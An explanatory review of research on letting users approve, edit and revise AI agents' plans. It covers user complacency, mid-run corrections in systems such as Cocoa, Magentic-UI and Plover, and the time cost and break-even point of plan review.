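Plan approval could easily create the conditions for complacency. Part of its appeal is that users can do other work while the agent runs, and that work then competes for their attention.

Editing a plan might also make people more willing to leave the agent unsupervised, whether or not the edits improve the plan. He and colleagues cite 2018 research by Dietvorst and colleagues on algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to use an algorithm they know makes mistakes. People are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, because this gives them a sense of control. The risk in co-planning is that users feel more in control than they are. For example, a user who has corrected the pick-up stop may feel in charge of the whole booking, even though the agent could still choose the wrong departure.

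The plan-then-execute study found no sign of this. After the six tasks, participants filled in a questionnaire about how reliable and predictable the assistant was, what they thought of its developers' intentions and how much they trusted it. Neither editing plans nor supervising the agent had a significant effect on their answers.

### Supervising the agent with and without plan editing

Of the people who supervised the agent while it worked, 64 had to use the plan as written and 60 could edit it first. If editing made people complacent, those who could edit should have let more execution errors through.

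The trip to Japan is the best test because the plan was sound but the agent usually chose the wrong itinerary. Supervisors saw each action on a card and could press "Proceed" or correct it. After the action ran, they either had the agent try again or moved on to the next step.

In He and colleagues' example run, the card for the second step selected route 1, but the correct answer was route 2. To notice the error, a participant had to check the itineraries against a request that listed seven attractions, a fixed date for the deer park in Nara, and departure and return times.

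Of the people who could not edit the plan, 23% got a correct result (about 15 of 64), compared with 22% of those who could (about 13 of 60). The results are also similar for the other two correct plans, once we leave out the plans that editing made worse:

| Task | Correct results without editing | Correct results with editing | Calibrated trust in the result without editing | Calibrated trust in the result with editing |
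|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 89% | 88% | 92% | 86% |
| Flights | 91% | 98% | 92% | 94% |
| Trip to Japan | 23% | 23% | 38% | 42% |

He and colleagues found no significant differences in calibrated trust between the groups. Leaving out the damaged plans is sensible because including them would mix bad editing with bad supervision. But it probably also removes some of the least careful people from the editing group, which makes that group look more watchful than it was.

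The trust scores show that users had little watchfulness to lose. For the trip to Japan, 38% of the people who could not edit had calibrated trust, so 62% misjudged their result. Only 23% had a correct result, so at least 39% must have trusted a wrong one, which is about half of everyone who got a wrong result. The same calculation gives at least 45% for people who could edit. These people had approved the agent's choice, seen the outcome and still thought it was right.

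This also makes the comparison a weak test of complacency. Supervision added only about 17 percentage points to the agent's success rate on this task. If editing had made people stop paying attention altogether, their success rate would have dropped by about that much. But with groups this small, the true difference could easily be 15 points in either direction, so the study can rule out little short of a complete loss of attention.

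The comparison has other limits:

- It measured results, not attention. Someone who studied the itineraries and chose the wrong one counts the same as someone who pressed "Proceed" without reading.
- Participants had to press at least two buttons for every step, unlike Claude Code users in auto mode, and the study gave them nothing else to do meanwhile.
- Everyone saw the plan, so the study can't show what would have happened if the agent had started without showing one.

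One result does fit the research on automation. People with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at telling correct results from wrong ones (correlation −0.20), and so were people who tend to trust automation (−0.17). Both correlations are weak, and neither was significant for judgements of the plan. Still, they suggest that experience with assistants does not make people better at supervising them.

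### Did editing make people more confident?

Participants also rated their confidence in each task at the planning and execution stages. Those who neither edited nor supervised were the most confident at both stages. People who could edit the plan were significantly less confident in it than this group, the opposite of what we would expect if editing gave false reassurance. Supervising also lowered people's confidence in the execution.

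This counts against the simplest version of the complacency explanation, that a user who fixes a plan feels reassured and becomes less watchful. However, He and colleagues report significant differences only in comparisons with the fully automatic group. They do not report one between the two groups that supervised the agent, which is the comparison that matters most here.

Lower confidence also doesn't mean that users check more closely. The people who edited may have found the editor difficult and doubted their own changes. A user who feels unsure about a plan but doesn't know what to look for is in a poor position to supervise the agent.

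### How Cocoa's users spent their time

The Cocoa study has a more direct measure of attention. Feng and colleagues coded the video recordings to see how the 16 scientists divided each session of about 25 minutes:

| Share of the session | Cocoa | Chat window |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the agent's output | 33.6% | 54.1% |
| Correcting the output or doing steps themselves | 15.2% | 3.1% |
| Planning, or prompting for new work | 21.5% | 17.4% |
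| None of these | 29.7% | 25.4% |

The differences in inspecting and correcting were statistically significant, but the difference in planning was not. Participants spent much of the time in the last row waiting for the system or answering the researcher's questions.

Users spent about five fewer minutes looking at the agent's output in Cocoa than in the chat window, which could suggest complacency. But they spent about three more minutes changing it, and it is hard to correct a list of papers without reading it. Together, the two activities took up 48.8% of the session in Cocoa and 57.2% in the chat window, a gap of about two minutes. Cocoa's users also deleted an average of 2.1 of the 12.9 items the agent returned per step, so they were not accepting everything. Feng and colleagues interpret the figures as a shift from passive reading to active involvement, which seems right to me.

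Still, the figures don't show how plan approval affects attention. Cocoa differs from a chat window in many ways, and its paper cards may be quicker to read than a long chat message. The researchers acknowledge that a chat agent that had to show an editable plan first would have been another strong baseline. The categories also don't match exactly, since Cocoa's correction time includes steps that people did themselves. And the researchers planted no errors, so there is no way to know whether someone who spent five fewer minutes inspecting the output missed anything.

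Many participants ran the plan one step at a time so they could check the result before the agent continued. P8 and P9 preferred to run everything at once, and P8 reasoned that if no edits were needed, the work was already moving ahead. Running everything at once is sensible for a literature search, where a mistake means a rerun, but risky for an agent that can make payments.

### Leaving Magentic-UI to run

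Mozannar and colleagues gave their 12 participants three tasks at once, so they had the competing demands that encourage complacency. Several participants said they would want to run tasks in the background like this. P12, who was uneasy about having an agent act on their behalf at all, thought watching it the whole time "defeats the whole purpose".

P9 felt confident leaving the agent to run because it seemed to have "a lot of safeguards". P9 later noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website, admitted that this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway. P5 and P12 also trusted results when they weren't sure the agent had approached the task correctly.

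P9 saw the problem, so this was not a lapse in attention but something closer to an error of commission. It may also have been a reasonable choice for someone who was never going to buy the tickets. P1 made a similar choice more openly, accepting five tuna recipes out of six as "probably good enough". Researchers who count every uncorrected error as complacency would count P1 as complacent, even though P1 knew about the missing recipe and didn't mind.

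Four people checked the agent's work only if something in the output looked wrong. They could notice an empty file this way, but not a plausible price from the wrong website.

All 12 participants could review the plan, so the study can't show whether they would have been more careful without that review. P9 also spoke of safeguards in general, which may have included the approvals the agent requests before risky actions. Those approvals might stop an unwanted payment, but they aren't designed to catch a wrong price.

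### What recent studies found about monitoring agents

Newer research on agents measures watchfulness more closely, although the studies below do not test plan approval. In the most thorough, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tracked the gaze, heart activity, clicks and typing of 36 programmers as they completed Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed its checks, and sometimes code with a silent defect, which passed the checks but was wrong.

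Participants usually spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when they were highly confident. Some ran generic checks, some never produced evidence that would have revealed the defect, and some saw such evidence and misinterpreted it. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore distinguish how careful people feel, how much they appear to check, and whether they check the part of the work that matters. A user who pressed "Proceed" on every step of the trip to Japan would appear to be checking but might not check the part that matters.

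Before this experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Another examined the system's work at first and stopped once it seemed to be doing well. Some knew they were not checking and had decided the task wasn't worth the effort, while others realised only later. One of them started paying attention again when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

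*Let the Agent Do It* (2026) found the same drift among software practitioners. Of those surveyed, 40.2% reported letting the agent run with little active monitoring, and 31.8% reported paying less attention after it had performed reliably several times. One interviewee worried about permission requests at first but "stopped caring" because they were all so similar. Something similar could happen with plans. Someone who has approved 50 good plans may accept the 51st without reading it, and then expect the agent to do as well as before. A half-hour session with six tasks is probably too short to reveal this.

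These self-reports don't show whether paying less attention let more errors through. If the agent had become reliable at a particular kind of task, paying less attention would have been the right decision.

Approving a plan could also make people better supervisors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a person overseeing an agent has to keep track of its goals, its multi-step plan, what it has already done and what it is doing now, and that current interfaces don't give people enough help remembering all this. A plan that the user has read and approved could reduce that load. If the plan specifies the 8:15 shuttle and the browser shows 8:45, the user can compare the two. The plan wouldn't help with choices it left open, such as which itinerary to select.

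### An experiment that would answer the question

A better experiment would randomly assign some participants to approve a plan, place the errors in the execution and record how people check the agent's work. Participants could sort emails while the agent books shuttles and hotels for them, which would give them a reason to look away. The agent would work in a simulated browser without asking for confirmation at each step.

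One group would see no plan. A read-only group would see a plan with a truthful note that an expert had checked it. An approval group would see the same plan and note, but could edit the plan and would have to accept it before the agent started. The read-only group is necessary to separate the effect of accepting a plan from the effect of knowing it is good, since only the second is a legitimate reason to relax.

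Every plan would be sound, and the agent would make the same mistakes in every group. Some mistakes would depart from the plan, such as booking the 8:45 shuttle instead of the 8:15. Others would be poor choices that the plan left open. Eye tracking and click logs would show how often people looked at the agent's browser and opened its record of actions, and the researchers would count how many mistakes they caught. Comparing the approval group with the read-only group could then have several outcomes:

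| Checking in the approval group | Mistakes caught | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Less | About as many | People save effort at no cost, as Mozannar and colleagues hope |
| Less | Fewer | Approval makes people complacent |
| About the same | Fewer | People look without evaluating, like some of the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues |
| About the same or more | More | Reviewing the plan helps people notice when the agent departs from it |

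Most runs should contain no mistakes, because people have little reason to relax around an agent that fails constantly. The first mistake each person encounters would be the cleanest test, because catching it could make them more watchful for the rest of the session. Measuring only one mistake per person would require many participants. If 60% of the read-only group caught their first mistake, the researchers would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 45%. That is almost three times the size of the groups in the plan-then-execute study.

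## Does it help to let users revise the plan while the agent works?

People who can change the plan partway through a task feel more in control of the agent, and in one test an expert's corrections fixed most of the runs that had gone wrong. Neither finding shows that changing the plan mid-task leads to better work than only editing it beforehand.

### Why a plan fixed in advance falls short

A plan made before the agent starts depends on what the user knows and wants at that moment, and the first results can change both. Before building Cocoa, the document editor for scientists, Feng and colleagues interviewed nine doctoral students about how they plan their research. One treated reading the literature as part of planning, because earlier papers can already settle a hypothesis. If a search turns up the experiment the student meant to run, the steps for designing it are pointless.

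Other problems appear only once the agent acts. In the Magentic-UI study, participants noticed that the agent had picked Monday prices for a weekend visit, looked for hotels in a blog post instead of on a travel site, and assumed that someone pricing aquarium tickets did not live in Washington state. A user could not spot the last mistake by reading a plan step such as "find the ticket prices."

Noticing a fault in the plan doesn't help much if the user can't fix it. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a round-trip shuttle, and the plan leaves out the return trip. If the interface only lets her approve or correct the listed actions, she may see that the return booking is missing but have no way to add it.

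Agents can also revise their own plans, as Magentic-UI's Orchestrator does, but only if they have evidence that the plan isn't working. Mozannar and colleagues ran the system without users on WebGames, a set of 53 browser puzzles that reveal a password when solved. It replanned in 52.9% of these tasks, roughly as often as it failed. The researchers attribute this to the password, because an agent that hasn't found it has clear evidence that it isn't finished. Most everyday tasks offer no such evidence. A booking site confirms an 8:45 shuttle in the same way as an 8:15 one, so the user may be the only one who can tell that the plan needs to change.

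### How Cocoa turns a plan into a notebook

Cocoa's design comes from computational notebooks, documents where data scientists write code in blocks called cells. They can run one cell, read its output, change the code and run it again before moving on, or run all the cells at once. In Cocoa, each step of the plan works like a cell.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional researcher, Nora, who wants to know how AI agents could gather feedback from people. She picks a plan that lists relevant topics, searches for papers and draws connections between them. She gives herself step 2, choosing some papers for the agent to start from, and leaves most of the searching to the agent.

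When she presses "Run all", the agent lists the topics and stops at step 2, which Cocoa highlights in orange to show that it needs her input. She looks up papers in a side panel and adds a few that a collaborator recommended. The agent then continues from her list. She can also open the output of the agent's steps in the same panel, delete outdated papers and add ones the agent missed.

Partway through, Nora comes across an author whose work she wants to explore. She rewrites the next step to cover that author's papers and runs it again, and the agent automatically reruns the rest of the plan with the new results. She finds the agent's summary of common themes shallow, so she assigns that step to herself and reads the papers. The step after it now seems repetitive, so she deletes it.

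Nora can also pause the agent after any step and run the rest one at a time. She can't run steps out of order, because a later step may need the results of an earlier one. If a step fails, for example because a search finds nothing, Cocoa alerts her so that she can try again or do the step herself.

The option to keep a step came from the interviews with doctoral students, who wanted to do the higher-level reasoning and synthesis themselves. One valued the tinkering that leads to new ideas and said that "the process is as helpful as the final result", a reason for keeping a step that would still apply if the agent were better.

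### How Cocoa compared with a chat window

In the lab study, the 16 scientists rated Cocoa and the chat window on a scale from 1 to 5 after working with each:

| Median rating | Cocoa | Chat window | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to steer towards something helpful | 4 | 3 | 0.005 |
| Easy to use | 4 | 4.5 | 1.000 |
| General utility | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 |

Only the difference in steering was statistically significant, and it remained so after a correction for testing three ratings. No participant rated Cocoa below the chat window for steering.

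Feng and colleagues conclude that Cocoa gave people more control without making the system harder to use. The finding on ease of use is less certain. A sample of 16 can easily miss a modest difference, and participants got a tutorial for Cocoa but none for the chat window, because they already knew how to chat. The study suggests only that Cocoa is about as easy to use as chat after a short lesson.

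General utility combined three questions: whether the output was useful, whether it gave new insights and whether the participant understood the possible solutions better. Of the three ratings, it comes closest to measuring whether the work improved, and it showed no gain. The researchers were not surprised, since the answers also depend on how much someone had already thought about the question. They note that Cocoa received fewer very low ratings, which might mean that steering helped people avoid the worst results.

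The study can't show which of Cocoa's features people were responding to. Cocoa lets them edit the plan before it runs, stop between steps, correct a step's results and do some steps themselves, and the chat window allows none of this. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they could have tested a version with an editable plan but no way to run it step by step. If people had found that version just as easy to steer, revising the plan during the run would have added little to reviewing it beforehand.

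The interviews suggest that it did help. P6 said there was no easy way to fix a mistake in a chat because the agent wasn't following concrete steps, whereas in Cocoa they could go back to one step and change it. To avoid wasting later steps, P10 and P11 checked early ones before continuing. P15 found Cocoa easier to control because each step was so small, and gave the example of adding papers to a list. Adding papers corrects a step's result but doesn't change the plan. Some of the benefit may therefore come from fixing the agent's work between steps, even if the user never edits the plan.

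### A week of real research

Feng and colleagues invited all 16 participants to use Cocoa for another seven days on a research project of their choice, and seven agreed. The researchers gave them a manual, asked them to use the system for at least 90 minutes, and interviewed each of them for half an hour at the end.

In the lab, most people handed every step to the agent. During the week they did more steps themselves, mainly those that involved strategic decisions, developing an argument, running experiments or reading papers closely. P3 had the agent look up key literature, then did a step themselves, adding notes from interviews they had already conducted, and then had the agent suggest interventions based on both. P11 often kept the last step because it concerned the project's novel idea.

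The researchers attribute the change to familiarity with the agent and more time to think about which steps to keep. This seems likely, but the paper doesn't report how many steps people kept, so the size of the change is unknown. The seven volunteers may also have liked Cocoa more than the nine people who didn't take part, and the study had no comparison group using a chat window for a week.

Two participants' experiences that week also showed why someone might want to rerun only part of a plan. P12 was happy with the papers from an early search and wanted to improve only the next step, to find something different in them. P16 compared the process to debugging, because they could see the search terms and the list of papers separately and tell which parts needed work.

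One Cocoa participant, P10, couldn't tell whether the agent was using their other plans in the document to write a new one. It was, but Cocoa didn't show this, which makes the effect of a revision harder to predict. A few participants preferred to plan one step at a time when brainstorming, because they couldn't know what the second step should be before seeing the first result. For a literature review, where the steps are more predictable, people appreciated seeing the whole plan.

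### Editing by step or by phase

Cocoa lets people intervene between the steps of a task, but there are other places to divide the work. In an earlier project, Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, developed three versions of an AI assistant for analysing data:

- The conversational version solves the whole task and then accepts follow-up messages.
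- The stepwise version shows the assumptions behind each step, followed by the code for that step, and the user can edit the assumptions.
- The phasewise version splits the whole task into assumptions, a plan and code, and the user can edit each of the three. It organises the assumptions around the relevant columns of the dataset.

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether staff leave more often in departments with low pay. The phasewise version might list the assumption that "low pay" means below the company median, along with its other assumptions about the data, and she could correct it before the assistant wrote a plan around it. In the stepwise version, she would see this assumption only at the step that uses it. But if earlier steps have already run, she may have learned that a third of the pay records are blank and can take that into account.

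Editing by phase should therefore work well when the assistant has misunderstood the question, and editing by step when the data contains something unexpected. Feng and colleagues say the earlier interfaces reveal the model's hidden reasoning at each step, while their own system, Cocoa, divides the steps between the user and the agent. Analysts can also usually rerun their code without much trouble, but an agent that sends messages or spends money can't repeat its actions so easily.

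### Changing the plan during a run in Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI lets users pause the agent at any point, type a correction, adjust the upcoming steps or take over the browser. Ten of the 12 participants changed the plan during a run, with mixed success.

Participants' complaints give some idea of what was missing. Three (P8, P10 and P11) wanted changes to the plan to be more visible. Four (P5, P7, P11 and P12) wanted a third option, besides approving or rejecting, when the agent asked for permission to act. For example, someone asked to approve a large pizza may want to say "yes, but make it a small one".

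Another four (P1, P6, P8 and P12) wanted to go back to a completed step, change it and rerun the task from there, mainly to fix errors that had happened while they weren't watching. With three tasks running at once, it was easy to find a mistake late, when changing only the upcoming steps may not be enough. P8 also found it hard to work out what the agent had done without having seen it happen.

P5 and P6 appreciated it when the system adapted the plan after running into errors, but the agent ignored changes that P5 and other participants made themselves.

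### Plover keeps the proposed repair apart from the plan

Showing the user exactly what will change before the agent continues can make a mid-run change more reliable. *PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that does this for agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. One component plans and another carries out the steps, and both run on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

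Plover splits the plan into the steps the agent has completed (*C*) and the steps still pending (*U*). When the user makes a correction, the planner may rewrite only the second part:

(*C*, *U*) → (*C*, *U*′)

If the agent has completed three of seven steps, the user can revise steps 4 to 7 but can't delete or reword the first three. The revision can cover one step, a few consecutive steps or all the remaining steps.

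In Plover, users can make a correction by editing the plan, typing an instruction or drawing on a screenshot. Drawing helps when a screen has several similar items. For example, if the agent opens the wrong one of two supplier menus, the user can circle the right one. The planner then writes a revised plan, and Plover shows it next to the current one with a short summary of the differences. The current plan doesn't change until the user approves the revision. Plover keeps every approved version in a branching history, so the user can trace when and why the plan changed.

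Plover can propose a repair itself if the agent seems stuck. It checks whether the agent is repeating the same actions and whether recent screenshots look alike. Either sign alone could be harmless. For example, screenshots also look alike while a page is loading. Plover therefore stops the step only if both signs appear, then marks it as failed and proposes a recovery step with a brief explanation.

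Users can take direct control of the computer, but Plover doesn't add their actions to the plan, so the plan can fall out of date at the point where they stepped in.

### Did Plover's repairs work?

Venkatesan and colleagues tested an early prototype with six people from their university community who had used agents or automation tools before. All six found drawing on a screenshot more precise than words for pointing out a location. But one mistook the proposed plan for a list of additions to the current one, and another wanted to change one step without accepting the whole new plan. The researchers redesigned the interface in response but did not test the finished version with users.

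They evaluated the finished system on 38 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of computer tasks such as filling in a spreadsheet or finding a hotel. They chose tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had previously failed. Plover first attempted all of them without help, and completed 12. The first author then repeated the other 26 and corrected the agent along the way:

| Result without help | Tasks | Completed with help | Partly completed with help | Failed with help |
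|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly completed | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed | 16 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

Of the 26 tasks, 23 (88%) improved and 17 (65%) ended in complete success. The first author made about two corrections per task. A typed instruction took under 15 seconds, a direct edit to the plan under 20 and a drawing under 30.

These results are promising, but the person making the corrections had helped build the system. Venkatesan and colleagues chose an expert to find out whether the failures could be repaired at all, and they call the test an upper bound on what repair can achieve. An ordinary user would first have to notice that something was wrong and then work out what to change.

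The evaluation also did not compare the corrected runs with a second unaided attempt. In its first run, without help, Plover completed 12 tasks that the same model had previously failed. Plover's planner may explain some of these successes, but agents' results also vary from one attempt to the next. If a second unaided attempt had completed a fifth of the 26 remaining tasks, about five of the 17 successes after correction would not be due to the corrections.

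The test doesn't isolate changes made during the run either, because the first author could also edit the initial plan and the paper doesn't separate these edits from later ones. Direct edits to the plan were the least common kind of repair, used in six tasks. Typed instructions and the system's own recovery steps were each used in 12, and drawings in ten. So for an expert, the plan was often more useful for seeing and approving changes than for editing by hand.

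In two of the three remaining failures, which involved finding research papers and collecting information about restaurants, the plan was wrong from the start and the agent then drifted further off course. Three or four corrections per task were not enough to fix this. The researchers conclude that some errors need correcting during planning, because by the time they show up in the agent's actions, too many later steps depend on them. Localised errors, such as clicking the wrong menu, were much easier to repair during the run.

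A separate test shows how a bad plan can get that far. Venkatesan and colleagues used a program to click through five practical scenarios, kept 25 of the recorded sequences, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 describe each as a task. Plover then planned and carried out these tasks without help. 97% of the steps in its plans were concrete enough to carry out, but the plans covered only 62% of the phases in the recordings and often put them in a different order. Some of these differences may be harmless, since there is usually more than one way to do a task and the descriptions were guesses. Still, an agent can end up doing something the user didn't intend even when every step in its plan looks workable.

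### What should happen to steps that are already done?

Cocoa lets the user change a completed step and rerun everything after it, while Plover changes only the steps that haven't run yet.

Cocoa's approach suits a literature search, where running a step again takes some time and computing but does no damage. Cocoa replaces old steps after a change, but some participants wanted to keep them because their results could still be useful. Feng and colleagues suggest letting plans branch, so that a user can try other steps without losing the first ones.

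The same approach would be dangerous for an agent that books or buys things. Someone who changed the first step of a pizza order and reran the rest might receive two pizzas. Plover's rule avoids this repetition but doesn't undo the mistake. If the agent has already booked the 8:45 shuttle, changing the pending steps to book the 8:15 gives the user two seats unless the new plan also cancels the first one. The four Magentic-UI users who wanted to rerun a task from an earlier step would need a rerun for collecting tuna recipes and a cancellation step for anything the agent had already ordered.

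## What does plan review cost, and when is it worth asking for?

Reviewing a plan takes effort, time and patience, and on everyday errands the gains have been too small to show that it's worthwhile. A rough calculation from the plan-then-execute study suggests that reviewing every plan would raise the success rate only if more than about 70% of plans were flawed. Reviewing selected plans is easier to justify, for example when a mistake can't be undone or when the user knows something the agent doesn't.

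### Effort, time and repeated approvals

He and colleagues measured effort with NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire in which people rate the workload of a task on six scales. Taking part in planning made the errands more mentally demanding, rushed and frustrating. Supervising the agent's actions affected two other scales, effort and how well people felt they had performed. Participants filled in the questionnaire only once, after all six tasks, so the results don't separate the workload of the three plans that needed fixing from that of the three that didn't.

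People who both edited plans and supervised the agent also took longer. The researchers had estimated 30 minutes for the study and paid this group for 10 more (£1.35 each at £8.10 an hour), or about 100 seconds for each of the six tasks. This estimate is rough because it is based on payment rather than measured time and includes supervision. But the spreadsheet study by Kumar and colleagues found a similar increase of 1.6 minutes per task in Plan Mode.

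Some of the effort of plan review comes from the interface. A few Magentic-UI users found the plans wordy and disliked having to approve a plan change they had just requested. The second approval lets users catch a requested change that the model dropped when rewriting the plan. A system could often avoid this step by applying direct edits exactly as the user made them. When a model has to interpret a comment, the system could show only the lines that changed.

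More people, eight of the 12 participants, complained about delays, which Mozannar and colleagues call the main pain point and attribute to both the model and the application. Four thought that running several tasks at once, with safeguards, would make the delays easier to accept. Plan review makes running several tasks at once harder, because the user has to be there when each plan appears. If someone sends a request just before lunch and forgets to approve the plan, the agent will have done nothing by the time they return.

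### Can a faster draft shorten the wait?

*Interactive Speculative Planning* (Hua, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to shorten the wait by running two agents at once. A fast but less capable agent drafts each step, and a slower, stronger agent works out the same step to check it. The slow agent starts on the next step before it finishes checking the current one, assuming that the fast agent's draft is right.

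In the paper's example, someone has paid a restaurant bill and wants to collect money from three friends. The fast agent proposes "split money" as step 1, and both agents start on step 2. By the time the slow agent confirms step 1, its work on step 2 is already under way. For step 2, the fast agent proposes requesting money from the first friend, but the slow agent proposes verifying that friend's account on Venmo, a payment app. Because they disagree, the system uses the slow agent's step and discards everything that followed from the fast agent's version.

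If the fast agent takes *a* seconds per step and the slow agent takes *t*, a plan of *n* steps normally takes *n* × *t* seconds. If the two agents always agree, and carrying out the steps takes no time, it can take as little as

(*n* − 1) × *a* + *t*

With 10 steps, a fast agent that needs 2 seconds per step and a slow one that needs 8, the time falls from 80 seconds to 26 if the agents agree on every step. If they never agree, the time stays at 80 seconds, at least in theory.

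The user can speed up planning too. The interface shows the fast agent's proposal, then the slow agent's version. If she gets tired of waiting for the slow agent, she can interrupt and type the step herself, and the system treats her entry as correct. She can also replace the slow agent's step when it briefly appears.

Hua and colleagues tested the method on two benchmarks. OpenAGI has 117 tasks that combine tools for images and text, and the part of TravelPlanner they used has 180 trips to plan. The slow agent always ran on GPT-4-turbo, and the fast agent could work up to four steps ahead. The table shows averages per task:

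| Benchmark and slow agent's method | Seconds, slow agent alone | Seconds, both agents | Cost, slow agent alone | Cost, both agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAGI, reasons and acts in separate calls | 43.6 | 33.9 | $0.071 | $0.122 |
| OpenAGI, reasons and acts in one call | 40.0 | 28.6 | $0.044 | $0.074 |
| OpenAGI, two agents debate each step | 182.7 | 105.4 | $0.216 | $0.297 |
| OpenAGI, acts without written reasoning | 5.8 | 4.6 | $0.001 | $0.001 |
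| TravelPlanner, reasons and acts in separate calls | 176.3 | 137.3 | $0.104 | $0.158 |
| TravelPlanner, reasons and acts in one call | 121.4 | 98.1 | $0.087 | $0.139 |
| TravelPlanner, two agents debate each step | 733.1 | 568.1 | $0.399 | $0.594 |

The method saved about a fifth of the time in most settings. It cost between 37% and 71% more in all but one setting, which used the much cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo as the fast agent. The largest time saving, 42% with debating agents on OpenAGI, is uncertain because a few extremely slow runs probably raised the average time without the method. Those run times averaged 183 seconds, with a standard deviation of 421. Some tasks took longer with two agents, mostly when the fast agent was often wrong. *Dynamic Speculative Agent Planning* (Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that was about as fast as the fastest comparable method, at 30%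 lower total cost.

The speed also came with some loss of quality on TravelPlanner. According to the earlier version of the paper, *Interactive Speculative Planning* (Hua, Wan and colleagues, 2024), the share of common-sense requirements that the plans met fell by six or seven percentage points in all three settings. This is probably because the system counted two steps as the same if they used the same tool and their details differed by only a few characters. A flight search for 13 March instead of 12 March would probably have passed, since the dates differ by one character.

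Hua and colleagues simulated users who lose patience after 5 to 21 seconds and counted how often they would want to interrupt. The method made the biggest difference for the most impatient users. In a separate simulation, more interruptions led to shorter waits, as expected, because each interruption replaced a wait with an answer. Neither simulation shows whether real people would find the interface less frustrating or type good steps.

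The bigger obstacle for co-planning is that the system carries out the fast agent's steps before the slow agent has checked them. With a real Venmo account, it could have sent a payment request to the first friend before the slow agent objected. Hua and colleagues therefore limit the method to low-stakes tasks. They suggest running the fast agent's actions in an isolated environment or having a person check them first, though a human check would bring back much of the wait. The user also has to watch closely, because she can't go back to an earlier step. A co-planning system could borrow the idea more safely by running harmless steps, such as searches, while the user reads the plan.

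### A break-even calculation

Even if drafting a plan took no time, reviewing it would help only if the repairs to bad plans outweighed the damage to good ones. The study by He and colleagues allows a worked example, because people did the same six tasks with and without plan editing. For each task, I averaged the share of correct results across the two groups that could not edit the plan, then across the two that could:

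| Task | Correct without editing | Correct with editing | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 0.0% | 11.5% | +11.5 |
| Credit card payment | 75.0% | 70.5% | −4.5 |
| Television repair | 43.0% | 44.0% | +1.0 |
| **Average, flawed plans** | 39.3% | 42.0% | **+2.7** |
| Alarm | 92.0% | 78.5% | −13.5 |
| Flights | 94.5% | 91.0% | −3.5 |
| Trip to Japan | 14.5% | 12.5% | −2.0 |
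| **Average, correct plans** | 67.0% | 60.7% | **−6.3** |

Let *f* be the share of plans that are flawed. Reviewing every plan then changes the success rate by

*f* × 2.7 − (1 − *f*) × 6.3

percentage points. Setting this to zero gives

*f* = 6.3 ÷ (2.7 + 6.3) = 0.70

so review raises the success rate only if more than about 70% of plans are flawed. In the study, half of them were, and the formula gives a loss of 1.8 points.

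This example shows how to do the calculation, but its result shouldn't be applied to today's agents. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, the editor had no undo button, and only the differences for the currency exchange and the alarm were statistically significant. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the calculation. Among people who supervised the agent, editing raised the success rate by 8.7 points on flawed plans and lowered it by 3.0 points on correct ones, so editing breaks even when about 26% of plans are flawed. Among those who didn't supervise, editing lowered the average success rate for both kinds of plan, so it wouldn't be worthwhile at any share of flawed plans. Supervisors may have caught some of their own bad edits, but the difference between the groups could also be chance.

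The calculation also leaves out the user's time. Suppose a successful result saves her an hour, and reviewing the plan takes 1.6 minutes, as in the spreadsheet study. Since 1.6 minutes is 2.7% of an hour, review has to raise the success rate by 2.7 percentage points to save as much time as it takes. In this example, review raises the success rate by that much only when the plan is flawed, so she would recover the time only if every plan were flawed.

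### When should an agent ask for review?

A more general version of the rule is that review is worthwhile if

*V* × (*f* × *g* − (1 − *f*) × *h*) > *c*

where *g* is how much review raises the chance of success when the plan is flawed, *h* is how much it lowers that chance when the plan is sound, *V* is the value of success and *c* is the cost of the user's time and effort. None of these is the same for every task, which is why asking for review every time is unlikely to be the best policy.

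Better models reduce *f*, the share of plans that are flawed. If one plan in ten is flawed, users review nine sound plans for every flawed one, so review is worthwhile only if the gain from reviewing a flawed plan is more than nine times the loss from reviewing a sound one. In the AMBIPOM tests, GPT-5-mini wrote only five flawed plans for 200 questions, which would require the gain to be more than 39 times the loss. Designers can reduce the loss with an undo button and a clear view of what each edit changed, and they can ask for review only when there is some sign of trouble.

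For example, suppose an automatic checker flags 80% of flawed plans and 5% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 plans, 100 of them flawed, it would flag 80 flawed plans and 45 sound ones. The user would review 125 plans instead of 1,000, and 64% of those would be flawed instead of 10%. The other 20 flawed plans would go ahead without review. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how even an imperfect checker can save most of the review effort.

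**Irreversible errors** make success more valuable, so the user's time matters less. But higher stakes alone don't lower the 70% break-even share in the worked example, because a careless edit can also cause a serious mistake. The share falls if the errors that review prevents are worse than the ones it introduces. For example, sending money to the wrong account because of a flawed plan might be ten times as bad as leaving an errand undone because of a bad edit. The break-even share would then be 6.3 ÷ (10 × 2.7 + 6.3), or about 19%.

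For these errors, the best time to ask is often just before the action, when the user can see the actual price or recipient. Magentic-UI does this with an "action guard". Developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user before actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and goes ahead with those that never are, such as scrolling. For the rest, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask. Six of the 12 participants thought the system didn't need to ask before adding items to a cart, and four supported asking before payments. This suggests people accept interruptions more readily when the reason is obvious.

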